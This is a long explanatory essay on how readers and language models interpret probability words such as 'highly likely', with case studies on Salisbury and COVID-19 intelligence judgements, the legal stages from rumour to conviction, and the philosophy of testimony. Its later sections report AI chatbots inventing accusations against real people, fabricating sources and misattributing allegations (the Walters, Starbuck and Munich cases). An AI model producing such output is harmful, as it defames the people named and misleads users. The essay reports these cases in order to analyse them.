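Ordinary usage of probability words is fairly stable on average. In *The interpretation of verbal probabilities*, Vogel, Ostermann and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier research and found a consensus across studies on the meaning of 35 expressions, whose numerical values rose in a roughly straight line. The studies also differed considerably, which they treat as a limitation.

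Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined those figures with three older studies. Their averages are 85% for "very likely", 66% for "likely", 46% for "possible" and 20% for "unlikely". A review of health research, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reports almost the same average for "very likely", 84%.

The average number people attach to a word like "likely" is a poor guide to what one writer meant by it. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews suggest that each person uses such words consistently, but people differ a good deal from one another. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. The health review found wide variation within and between studies.

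The review *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* seems to contradict this, since it concludes that laypeople and health professionals interpret five probability terms reliably. The two results are compatible if "reliably" refers to the numbers that studies report for whole groups. A group average is useful to a doctor writing one leaflet for thousands of patients, but it doesn't show a town council what one investigator meant by "highly likely" in one letter. The council could reasonably read the phrase as something like 80–95%, and the investigator could settle the matter by giving a number.

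The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments on how readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms. Readers' interpretations matched the official definitions poorly, and access to a table converting the terms to numbers improved the match only slightly. Readers also took high-probability terms to mean lower probabilities than defined, and low-probability terms to mean higher ones.

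*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of presenting ICD 203's terms to 924 people. Readers' interpretations came closest to the official meanings when the numerical range appeared in brackets directly after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Intelligence reports often rate analytic confidence as well as the likelihood of an event, and readers mistake the confidence rating for a probability. PHIA defines analytic confidence as the "soundness and stability" of the foundations on which analysts assessed a likelihood such as "highly likely". British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

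Analytic confidence is close to what Keynes called weight, but it also covers the quality of the analysis and the pace of events. Two investigators may both think there is a 60% chance that the treasurer is guilty, but if one has read every bank record and the other has read a single page, only the first can claim high confidence.

"Low confidence" is therefore a reason to expect the judgement to change and to give more relative weight to any good evidence from elsewhere. It doesn't mean "probably false", and it isn't a reason to reduce the stated probability automatically, since a competent analyst has already allowed for thin evidence in choosing it.

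The two ratings are not fully independent. A 2019 paper from the American National Intelligence University calls them "separate but not separable" and gives two invented forecasts. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", with moderate confidence, is plausible. "Sylvania almost certainly will invade", with low confidence, is nonsensical, because an analyst with weak evidence should not be almost certain. A low-confidence judgement should therefore usually not be near either end of the likelihood scale.

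American practice has been less tidy than these definitions. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the scheme. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it. The paper also criticises the original 2007 version of ICD 203 for requiring confidence levels without defining them, which led agencies to adopt different criteria, and says that "moderate" seems to have become the default. ODNI's current version forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers found the combination confusing.

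### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told the House of Commons that someone had poisoned them with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Russia had developed. She said it was "highly likely that Russia was responsible", citing government scientists' identification of the agent, Russia's ability to produce it, its record of state-sponsored assassinations, and an assessment that it saw some defectors as legitimate targets.

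On PHIA's current yardstick, "highly likely" would mean that the odds of Russian responsibility were between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. Those odds are high enough to justify demanding an explanation, but they leave a 10% to 20% chance that the claim is false. May did not say she was using the scale, so this reading is an inference about how her officials drafted the sentence.

The exact claim matters as much as the probability. May offered two explanations, a direct act by the Russian state or a loss of control over the nerve agent that let others obtain it. A reader on 12 March could therefore conclude that Russia was very probably responsible in one of these ways. May gave no figure for the narrower claim that Moscow had ordered the attack, but that claim must have been less probable than the two explanations together.

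Two days later May told the Commons there was no alternative to the conclusion that the Russian state was culpable. The main public development in between was that Russia had not given the explanation she demanded. This supports the stronger claim only to the extent that a guilty government was more likely than an innocent one to reject a British ultimatum. Since an innocent government might well have rejected it too, a reader with only the public evidence had little reason to be much more confident than May had been in her first statement. May's government also had intelligence it did not publish.

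More evidence came later, and in September 2018 British prosecutors announced charges, including conspiracy to murder, against two men who had travelled under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Theresa May said both were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Prosecutors authorised charges against a third man in 2021, but no court has tried any of the three.

The same type of nerve agent killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, in July 2018. Lord Hughes, who chaired the public inquiry into her death, reported in December 2025 that GRU officers had carried out the attack on Skripal and that President Putin must have authorised it. Russia has denied involvement throughout, and the first two suspects said on Russian television that they had gone to Salisbury as tourists.

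The inquiry's conclusions are firmer and more specific than May's first statement. "Highly likely" can still have been the right phrase on 12 March, because claims rated 80–90% likely should prove true in most cases. A model should keep the phrase when describing what was known that week, but report the inquiry's findings and Russia's denial when describing what is known today.

### The origin of COVID-19

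American judgements about the origin of COVID-19 express a modest likelihood and rest on a weak basis. In a summary that ODNI declassified in August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an infected animal. The FBI favoured a laboratory-associated incident, with moderate confidence. By 2023 the Department of Energy also favoured a laboratory-associated origin, with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but that both remained plausible.

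If those are the only two possibilities, "more likely" puts a research-related origin above 50%. How far above is unstated, but low confidence makes a figure near certainty hard to defend. A reader in January 2025 could therefore believe that the CIA leaned towards a research-related origin and might change its view on fairly modest new evidence. It would have been an overstatement to say that the CIA had concluded that the virus escaped from a laboratory, and just as wrong to infer from its low confidence that it thought a laboratory origin improbable.

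The wording made both mistakes easier to make. The 2021 summary and the CIA's 2025 statement each put a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, which analysts should not do under ICD 203. Readers have to know that "low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, while "more likely" compares the explanations.

The agencies share much of their intelligence and all read the same scientific papers, so five low-confidence judgements for one explanation are much weaker evidence than five independent investigations would be.

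### How language models translate the words

A model that reads "highly likely" in a report has to interpret how much confidence the phrase expresses, even if it never states a number. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether ten models could report how sure a speaker was, regardless of what the models themselves believed. Seven of the ten turned such phrases into numbers much as people do. However, whether the statement was actually true affected the models' numbers considerably more than people's. The models gave the same phrase a higher number when they believed the statement.

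In a contested case, this leads a model to count its prior twice. A model with a high prior for the treasurer's guilt may take the investigator's "likely" to mean 80%, while one with a low prior may take it to mean 60%. Each then combines that number with the same prior that influenced it.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (August 2026) tested the words without a surrounding statement. They tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open-weight models. They asked each model ten times for the probability that each of eleven phrases stands for, and compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people.

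The models put the phrases in the same order as people and gave almost exactly 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The other phrases came out somewhat higher than the human averages. The sums that Petridis and colleagues report for pairs of opposites give the size of the shift:

| Pair | Sum of human averages | Sum of model averages | Average rise per word |
|---|---|---|---|
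| "Very unlikely" and "very likely" | 93 | 96 | 1.4 points |
| "Improbable" and "probable" | 84 | 91 | 3.6 points |
| "Unlikely" and "likely" | 85 | 96 | 5.4 points |

The list did not include "highly likely", but the closest phrase on it, "very likely", belongs to the pair with the smallest shift. Petridis and colleagues suspected that negative words such as "unlikely" rise more than positive ones, by about 2 points on average. They call this only suggestive, because the difference was of borderline statistical significance and disappeared when they also asked the models for reasons.

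The gap between models and people was by far the largest for "possible", which models put at about 51 on average and people at 37. The human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one that takes "possible" to mean something near zero and one that takes it to mean something near 50. Kent wanted the word to signal that no estimate was available. A model that reads "it is possible that the treasurer took the money" as a 51% chance mistakes a sentence that declines to give odds for a claim that she is slightly more likely guilty than not.

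Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across attempts, but it did not bring them closer to the human averages, and it made the models differ more from each other. It also caused some odd failures. For example, the explanations from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes led to an answer of 50% or even 90% for "impossible".

The same study tested whether models could translate a number into a phrase and back. The researchers gave a model a number and asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. If a model calls 70 "likely" and later says that "likely" means 75, its error is 5 points. Some error is unavoidable because a model has a limited number of phrases. If a model returns k different numbers, evenly spaced, they divide the scale into bands 100/k wide. A random starting number is on average a quarter of a band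 from the middle of its band, so the minimum average error is 25/k. A model that always answers 50 has an average error of 25.

GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points, when the lowest possible with the 15 numbers it used was 1.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had errors of 6.0 and 6.6, and GPT-4o had 7.1. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error of 15, while GPT-5.4 nano and small versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama had errors of 26 to 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Mistral's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Model size therefore matters if a system uses a small model to turn reports into scores and a larger one to turn the scores back into prose.

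The study by Duan and colleagues appears to contradict these findings. On a set of science questions, they put GPT-4o's "very likely" at 0.355, against a human average of 0.853, and its "likely" at zero, against 0.655. Petridis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, as one of 19 models, and found that it translated the words quite consistently.

Differences in method explain most of the disagreement. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions using uncertainty phrases, checked which answers were right, and fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers predicted correctness as well as possible. They never asked the model what "very likely" means. A value of zero for "likely" means that the fit linked the word with wrong answers. By the same method, a weather forecaster who knows what "likely" means but forecasts badly would get a low value for the word.

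The fitted values are also too unstable to serve as definitions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, "not completely confident" had a value of 0.760 on the science questions and 0.003 on the medical ones. On the medical questions, "highly probable" was 1.000 and "highly likely" was 0.008, although people treat the two as near synonyms. In the GPT-4o results, eight expressions share exactly the value 0.355, including "because", which isn't a hedge, so the fit probably had few examples of each.

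Duan and colleagues' comparison with the human table suggests a smaller gap. When they scored models' answers using the ordinary human values for hedges, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics. These results concern how far to trust a model's own hedges. A model reading the investigator's letter has to interpret someone else's, which is the skill that Belém and colleagues and Petridis and colleagues measured.

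Petridis and colleagues tested newer models on probability words with no claim attached. The close match with human averages therefore does not show that these models have lost the bias that Belém and colleagues found, in which earlier models' readings of such words shifted with their own beliefs about the claim. The investigator's "highly likely" is attached to a claim about a particular person, so the same bias could affect how a newer model reads it.

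## What an allegation, a charge and a court finding each establish

An investigator's letter and a jury's verdict could support the same probability that the treasurer is guilty, but they result from different tests. The investigator read the bank records alone, and nobody questioned his reasoning or argued the treasurer's side. A jury would hear both sides, under rules about which evidence it may consider and how sure it must be to convict. A reader who knows which test a claim has passed can judge how firmly to state it.

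### From rumour to conviction

The table lists the stages that the accusation against the treasurer might reach in an American or English court. A real case can skip some, and the details vary between legal systems.

| Stage | Who has tested the claim | Standard of proof | What a model can accurately say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Nobody | None | "There are unconfirmed rumours about the missing money." |
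| Named allegation | Nobody, though the accuser can answer questions | None | "A former colleague alleges that she took the money." |
| Civil complaint | Nobody; the party that is suing wrote it | None for the facts | "The town is suing her and alleges that she took the money." |
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor, sometimes with a judge or grand jury | Often probable cause | "Prosecutors have charged her with theft." |
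| Settlement without admission | Nobody, beyond what the court had already decided | None for the facts | "She settled the lawsuit without admitting the allegations." |
| Civil finding | A judge or jury | Usually more likely than not | "A civil court found that she took the money." |
| Conviction | A judge or jury, unless she pleaded guilty | Beyond reasonable doubt | "A jury convicted her of stealing the money." |

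Allegations, charges and court findings differ in how much testing a claim has had, which is only a rough guide to whether it is true. Harry Markopolos's warning about Madoff was only a named allegation, but it was right. Prosecutors sometimes charge innocent people.

Repeating a rumour can do harm even when it is described as a rumour. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who notes that "rumor and gossip can be quite damaging, and can therefore be actionable". An allegation from a named person is more useful than a rumour because that person can be questioned.

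A civil complaint is one party's account, even though it looks official. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss it, the judge usually assumes that its factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid case. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) described Delaware's test as whether success is "possible, not probable". A complaint that passes may still fail later. A Georgia judge refused to dismiss Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*), but the court ruled for OpenAI the following year.

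A criminal charge means that a prosecutor thinks the evidence justifies a trial, but it is better evidence of guilt in some places than in others because the standard for charging varies. In the United States the standard is often probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime, which can fall short of "more likely than not". A grand jury, where there is one, normally hears only the prosecution's side. English prosecutors apply a stricter test and should charge only if they think a conviction is more likely than not.

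A settlement can be mistaken for a court finding because it can end in a document called a judgment. *Final Judgment as to Defendant Alfred Tobia, Jr*, from another case brought by the SEC, records that Tobia consented to it without admitting or denying the allegations and gave up his right to findings of fact. The court issued an order but did not decide what he had done. Some defendants settle because they are guilty and want to avoid a finding, but others are innocent and settle because a trial would cost more.

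Most civil cases use the "preponderance of the evidence" standard. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner writes in *The “She Said, He Said” Paradox and the Proof Paradox* that, on the orthodox view, evidence meets this standard if it makes the claim more likely than not. Some civil questions require the more demanding "clear and convincing" evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally refuse to express that standard as a percentage.

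If we nevertheless read "clear and convincing" as 75% and "beyond reasonable doubt" as 95%, a reader who starts at 10% needs a combined likelihood ratio above 9 to meet the ordinary civil standard, above 27 for clear and convincing evidence and above 171 for a criminal conviction. The colleague's allegation, with its ratio of 8, would fall just short of the ordinary civil standard.

A finding also covers only the question the court decided. If a civil court finds that the treasurer carelessly approved eleven payments, it has not found that she stole anything. Public inquiries also make findings, but in Britain they cannot convict anyone. The inquiry into Dawn Sturgess's death found that Russian military intelligence officers had carried out the Salisbury attack. A model should say that the inquiry "found" this and avoid calling the officers convicted murderers.

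A conviction is the strongest of these results, and a model can usually state as fact that the person committed the crime. A conviction can still be wrong, since some innocent people plead guilty and appeal courts sometimes overturn verdicts.

### Acquittals and dropped cases

If a jury acquits the treasurer, it has decided that the evidence left a reasonable doubt, which is different from deciding that she did not take the money. The acquittal still counts in her favour, because an innocent defendant is presumably more likely to be acquitted than a guilty one.

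If 80 of 100 defendants are guilty, and juries acquit 30% of the guilty and 95% of the innocent, then 24 guilty people and 19 innocent people go free. An acquittal in this example lowers the probability that a defendant is guilty from 80% to 56%. The figures are invented, but they show that an acquittal can lower the probability of guilt substantially and still leave guilt more likely than innocence.

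The two standards can also produce different results for the same events. In 1995 a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for Goldman's death. These verdicts are consistent, because a probability of 80% would meet the civil standard but not the criminal one. The juries also heard partly different evidence.

The meaning of a dropped case depends on why the prosecutors dropped it. If they discovered that somebody else had used the treasurer's password, that is strong evidence of her innocence, but if they dropped the case because a legal deadline had passed, that is no evidence either way. Neither an acquittal nor a dropped case is a finding of innocence, so some places have a separate procedure for establishing it. In California, for example, a person who was arrested can ask for a finding of "factual innocence".

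If a jury acquitted a defendant, a model should report the acquittal without claiming that the trial proved her innocent or that she got away with it. Mentioning only the charge would also mislead, even though the charge is a matter of record. If the model's training data ended between the charge and the acquittal, it will include only the charge, so the model should give the date of its information.

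### Trust by default and trust on independent grounds

Most accusations never reach a court, so readers have to judge them without a verdict. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's word alone is enough reason to believe them. One tradition, often traced to Thomas Reid, holds that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. Another, which draws on David Hume, holds that hearers may believe a speaker only if they have independent reasons to think the speaker is reliable.

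Default trust explains how people can know their own date of birth even though few have checked it. It is less helpful in a dispute. If the treasurer denies the theft, her denial is also testimony, and default trust covers it as much as the accusation. The reader needs something else to choose between the two claims, such as what each person was in a position to see. The reader also has a reason to doubt the accusation, because the colleague hasn't said how he knows.

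Requiring independent grounds avoids this problem, but a hearer who sets the requirement too high will never believe any accusation about private conduct. In *Banal Skepticism and the Errors of Doubt*, Gardiner argues that people who doubt rape accusations tend to demand too much before they will believe, and to underestimate how far-fetched the remaining innocent explanations are. They also mistake being able to imagine an innocent explanation for having a reason to doubt guilt. Someone else could have used the treasurer's password, for instance, but that possibility deserves weight only to the extent that it is likely.

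Undue doubt can also harm the accuser. *#MeToo & the role of Outright Belief (2022)* argues that ordinary people owe certain responses to victims of sexual assault, and that these are hard to give while suspending judgement. A post on a Cardiff University blog considers a similar argument, that people should start by believing a victim because disbelief causes further harm. The post raises the worry that this harm may be a reason only to express belief, since people can't make themselves believe something against their evidence. A language model can apply this distinction by offering care and practical help to a user who reports an assault, without telling anyone else that the accused person is guilty.

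How often a type of accusation is true also matters. Gardiner considers rape accusations that the accused denies, with no other significant evidence about the particular case, and says they are usually true. That claim does not carry over to colleagues who accuse town treasurers of theft, because their motives and opportunities are different. In the treasurer case, the allegation raised a 10% prior to 47%. Defenders of default trust and defenders of independent grounds can both accept that calculation, but the former would let the reader assume that the accusation is good evidence until something suggests otherwise, while the latter would want a basis for the assumed rate of false accusations.

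### The presumption of innocence

People often answer an accusation by saying that the accused is innocent until proven guilty. Bolinger (2021), in *#BelieveWomen and the ethics of belief*, asks what this principle means outside the law. Bolinger describes a pattern that became familiar on Twitter, in which a woman accuses a man of misconduct, he denies it, and somebody invokes the presumption of innocence and demands "real evidence" before anyone condemns him.

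The presumption of innocence can be read narrowly, as a rule that the state may not punish a defendant unless it proves its case. On a broader reading, it also governs what private people may believe, so a reader should think the treasurer innocent until a court convicts her.

The broader reading is hard to accept because it would require the investigator to believe that the person under investigation was innocent while writing that she was "highly likely" to be guilty. It would also require prosecutors to believe that everyone they charged was innocent. Even for a juror, the principle can't mean complete certainty of innocence. If a juror started with a zero probability of guilt, no evidence could support a conviction, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

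A more modest rule for belief survives these objections. A reader shouldn't treat a charge as extra proof on top of the evidence that led to it, because that would count the same evidence twice. The narrower reading also needs care about what counts as punishment, since bodies other than courts can ruin someone's life. If a chatbot tells thousands of users that the treasurer is a thief, she could lose her job without any trial.

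### The cost of a wrong accusation

A false belief that the treasurer is a thief could wrong her, unlike a false belief about the weather, which wrongs nobody. Some philosophers conclude that a belief that could wrong someone needs more evidence, a view called moral encroachment. Others think the harm a mistake could do affects only what people should do.

One argument for moral encroachment is that a man who firmly believes a woman is a thief has stopped considering other explanations, and may wrong her even if he never mentions it. An argument against it is that bank records are equally strong evidence however much depends on them. Disbelieving an accusation can also do harm. If disbelief wrongs a truthful accuser, as some have argued about #MeToo, the stakes alone do not tell a reader which mistake to avoid.

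The two views differ less than they seem to, because moral encroachment usually concerns outright belief and not probability. Both sides can agree that the allegation makes the probability of guilt 47% and that different actions require different probabilities. Suppose that publicly calling an innocent woman a thief is nine times as bad as failing to name a guilty one. Then naming her is justified only if the probability of guilt exceeds 90%. If missing a theft is nine times as bad as checking the accounts unnecessarily, the town should check them at any probability above 10%. At 47%, the town should check the accounts, but nobody should call her a thief. A model's answer is also an action with consequences for her, so on either view the model should apply the 90% threshold to "she stole the money".

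### The puzzle of bare statistics

A high probability does not always seem enough for a finding. Suppose ten town employees, including the treasurer, each spent a minute alone in a room containing ten envelopes of cash. Nobody could have taken more than one, and nine are now missing. Nothing shows which employee left without an envelope.

If nine of ten employees each took an envelope and there is no other evidence, the probability that the treasurer took one is 90%, well above the civil standard of "more likely than not". Most people think a court should not hold her liable on this evidence, because it would then have to hold all ten employees liable, although one is innocent. Yet a court might accept the word of an eyewitness who says he saw her pocket an envelope, even if he is right only 80% of the time. Philosophers call this the proof paradox.

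One common explanation is that the eyewitness's evidence is about her in particular. If she had left empty-handed, the witness would probably have said something different, but nine envelopes would still be missing. This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because confidence in an eyewitness also depends on statistics about how often eyewitnesses are right, and courts accept DNA evidence, whose strength depends on how common a genetic profile is in the population.

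Gardiner connects this puzzle to accusations. American schools and universities investigate sexual misconduct under Title IX, a law against sex discrimination in education, and she considers whether they should apply the preponderance standard or require clear and convincing evidence. The preponderance standard requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, so if accusations followed by denials are usually true, an accusation alone would meet it. Gardiner argues that this follows from the orthodox view but conflicts with plausible liberal and feminist claims. She traces both puzzles to the distinction between individualised evidence, which concerns a particular person, and evidence that does not.

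An accusation differs from the envelope case because an accuser names one person and claims to know what he did, while the evidence in the envelope case doesn't point to anyone in particular. But a reader who believes an accusation mainly because of how often such accusations are true is relying on evidence closer to that in the envelope case. A model can avoid this problem by keeping the statistic in its answer. For example, "Nine of the ten people who entered the room took an envelope, and nothing shows whether she was one of them" gives the user the 90% figure without turning it into a claim about her.

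### What each position implies for the treasurer

In the week of the allegation, before the investigator or the auditors have reported, the positions would lead a model to different answers:

| Position | What the model would tell the user |
|---|---|
| Testimony deserves trust by default | "A former colleague says that she took it. That is a reason to believe it unless you have grounds to doubt him, and he hasn't said how he knows." |
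| Testimony needs independent grounds | "A former colleague accuses her, but until he explains how he knows, his word isn't enough." |
| The presumption of innocence governs punishment alone | "She may have taken it, but nobody should punish her on this evidence." |
| The presumption of innocence also governs belief | "No court has convicted her, so you should believe that she is innocent." |
| Moral costs raise the evidence needed for belief | "You have reason to suspect her, but it would take much more to conclude that she is a thief." |
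| Moral costs raise the evidence needed only for action | "The accusation makes it considerably more likely that she took it. That justifies checking the accounts, but not dismissing her." |

Telling the user to believe in her innocence is the worst of these answers because it ignores the accusation. The others are all compatible with the facts that a former colleague accuses her, he has not explained what he bases this on, and no court or audit has confirmed it. A model can give the user these facts without settling the philosophical dispute.

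### Grybniak's suits against Google and X

Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits concern AI summaries of a real case that went through several of these stages. The Volokh Conspiracy counts them as the eighth and ninth American lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output. It notes that newspapers often face similar claims that a summary overstated what a document alleged.

Separately from its claim that he had failed to register the sale of his tokens, the SEC accused him of fraud in what he told buyers. It alleged that he exaggerated the number of users on his company's marketplace, misrepresented a partnership with a major software company and falsely claimed that the sale was "100% SEC compliant".

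When the court ruled against him and his company on registration in September 2024, it also rejected their defences that they had relied on lawyers and lacked fair notice of the law. The fraud claim remained for trial. Bloomberg Law's *Opporty Unable to Avoid SEC Enforcement Suit Over Token Offering* (2024) reported that the defendants "couldn't shake" that claim. The phrase meant that the fraud question was still open, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the court had found they committed fraud.

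The case settled in February 2025, before a trial could resolve the question. The final judgment prohibits Grybniak from violating the registration rules and two parts of an antifraud provision, Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3). That prohibition is not a finding that he had already violated them. He also agreed that the complaint's allegations would count as true and admitted, but solely for the purposes of bankruptcy law. This limits his ability to escape the penalty by going bankrupt. A model that quoted the clause without mentioning that it applies only to bankruptcy law would wrongly present a settlement without admission as a confession.

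Grybniak alleges that the AI output cited federal court rulings to support the claim that he was "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations and engaging in deceptive conduct". He also alleges that such output continued after he told both companies about the errors.

His own account needs checking too. He says he has never admitted fraud and no court has found him liable for it, which is consistent with the settlement and the 2024 ruling. He also says the case ended exclusively under "non-fraud/negligence provisions". *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Premiere Power, LLC et al* supports the part about negligence, since the court ruled for the SEC under the same two provisions on the ground that the defendant had been negligent. "Non-fraud" is more debatable, because both provisions are in a section that lawyers call antifraud, and one covers conduct that has the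 effect of a fraud on the buyer.

An accurate summary would separate the stages: "The SEC alleged that Grybniak misled investors. A court found that he had sold unregistered securities. He settled the rest of the case without admitting or denying the allegations." No court appears to have ruled on his suits against Google and X by early October 2026.

### Accusations that nobody made

Distinguishing allegations, charges and court findings does not help when a model invents the accusation. ChatGPT produced a false accusation against Mark Walters in what it presented as a summary of a lawsuit. Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025) points out that Walters was never a party to that lawsuit. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, the court relied on ChatGPT's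 warnings that its output could be inaccurate, and found that OpenAI had not been negligent. Riehl, who received the summary, never republished it, and Walters testified that it had done him no actual damage.

None of this made the output true. Cleary Gottlieb describes the judgment as the end of the case, but a model that later reads "court sides with OpenAI" should not infer that the accusation against Walters had any basis. The court decided whether OpenAI was liable, which is a separate question from whether the accusation was true.

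*Starbuck v. Google* is still at an early stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, claims that Google's AI products made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025. Nine of them are, at least in part, reports that other people had accused him of something, such as sexual assault or stalking. Others describe criminal convictions. If nobody made the accusation, "accused of" is just as false as "convicted of", though it is normally a more careful phrase. Starbuck also claims that the sources the AI gave were fabricated. Google has not argued that the statements are true.

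In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit. In her opinion, she assumed Starbuck's factual claims were true only for the purposes of that decision, and warned near the start that she would not always use words like "alleged". Many later sentences therefore read like findings of fact. A model that retrieved one of them without the warning could present Starbuck's version of events as the judge's conclusion.

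Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having an "engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google argues that these admissions are unreliable. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not discard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Outside that stage of a lawsuit, the admissions deserve little weight, because chatbots do not normally have access to other users' conversations and readily produce false statements about themselves.

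Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes that this concerns the company's knowledge, not the AI's. In July, Starbuck only had to show that actual malice was possible, but to win he will have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

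According to the opinion, Starbuck cites statements by Bard, an earlier chatbot, only as evidence that Google had warning of the problem, and is not suing over them. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) confused the claims by suggesting that Google might be liable for those statements. The suit was still active in mid-September 2026, when *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discussed it.

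A model can also attach a real allegation to the wrong party. In Germany, Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, linked two publishers to scams. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that a court in Munich found the Overview had confused them with other companies under suspicion. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. It also issued a temporary injunction against repeating them, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*. Adding "allegedly" would not have corrected the summaries, because nobody had made those allegations about the two publishers.

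## Whether models discount claims that are only reported or believed

To handle an allegation properly, a model has to distinguish the claim that something happened from the fact that it happened, and give the claim less weight than an established fact. A model can do one without the other, and researchers have tested the first far more than the second.

### What "knows" and "says" imply

"Know" is a factive verb, so "The investigator knows that the treasurer took the money" can be true only if the treasurer took it. With "says", "believes", "suspects" or "alleges" in place of "knows", the sentence can be true even if the treasurer did not take it.

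This difference helps a reader less than it seems to. Someone who reads in the local paper that town officials "know" who took the money has only the journalist's word for that. The journalist may have picked the verb carelessly, or the officials may have overstated their case. The reader should therefore ask how the officials found out, just as if the paper had printed "say". If a model treated every "knows" as proof, any writer could get it to accept a disputed claim by using that word.

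It is also a mistake to treat "she says it happened" as if it meant "it happened", since a report can be evidence for a claim without implying it. Jhang cites a study by Ross and Pavlick, who tested 137 verbs and found that both people and BERT, an early language model, tended to take the claim after the verb as true.

### Recognising a belief as a belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that test whether models can tell facts, knowledge and beliefs apart. In one task, the user says "I believe that..." and then asks "Do I believe that...?" about the same statement. The right answer is always yes, because the question is about the user's belief. Half of the statements are false, so the task can show whether a model is judging the statement's truth instead.

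The version that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives average results for models released before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and for GPT-4o and later models:

| Measure | Before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
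| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less often models acknowledged the user's false beliefs than true ones | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Fall in accuracy on other people's beliefs ("Mary believes that...") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost stopped making this mistake about Mary's beliefs, but they still made it about the user's. According to Nature Asia, models corrected the user's facts instead of acknowledging the user's belief. That would be a serious failing in a tool for mental health doctors, who often need to record a patient's false belief as part of a diagnosis.

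In the treasurer case, most of the beliefs belong to people other than the user. "The colleague believes that the treasurer took the money" has the same form as the sentence about Mary, so the newer models would probably attribute the belief correctly. Models did worse when users stated their own beliefs, which is the form of "I believe the treasurer took it." However, KaBLE's statements are clearly true or clearly false, while nobody knows whether the treasurer is guilty, so a model has no stored answer to correct the user with.

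### How the verb changes the result

KaBLE uses the verb "believe" to express beliefs. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person task with 18 expressions, including "was told", "read online" and "am 80% confident". They gave the same 1,000 statements to ten open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each expression, they calculated how much more accurate the models were on true statements than on false ones.

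The gap was 28 percentage points with "believe", 50 with "vaguely remember", 49 with "am certain" and −14 with "seriously doubt". The reversal for "seriously doubt" makes sense if models check the statement and then judge whether the user is right. A user who doubts a true statement is wrong, so the model would deny that the user doubts it.

The gap did not widen steadily as users claimed more confidence. When the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models answered at least 73% of questions correctly, and usually over 90%. At "100% confident", their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true ones barely changed. When a user claims complete certainty about something false, the model apparently corrects the claim, even though the user asked about something else.

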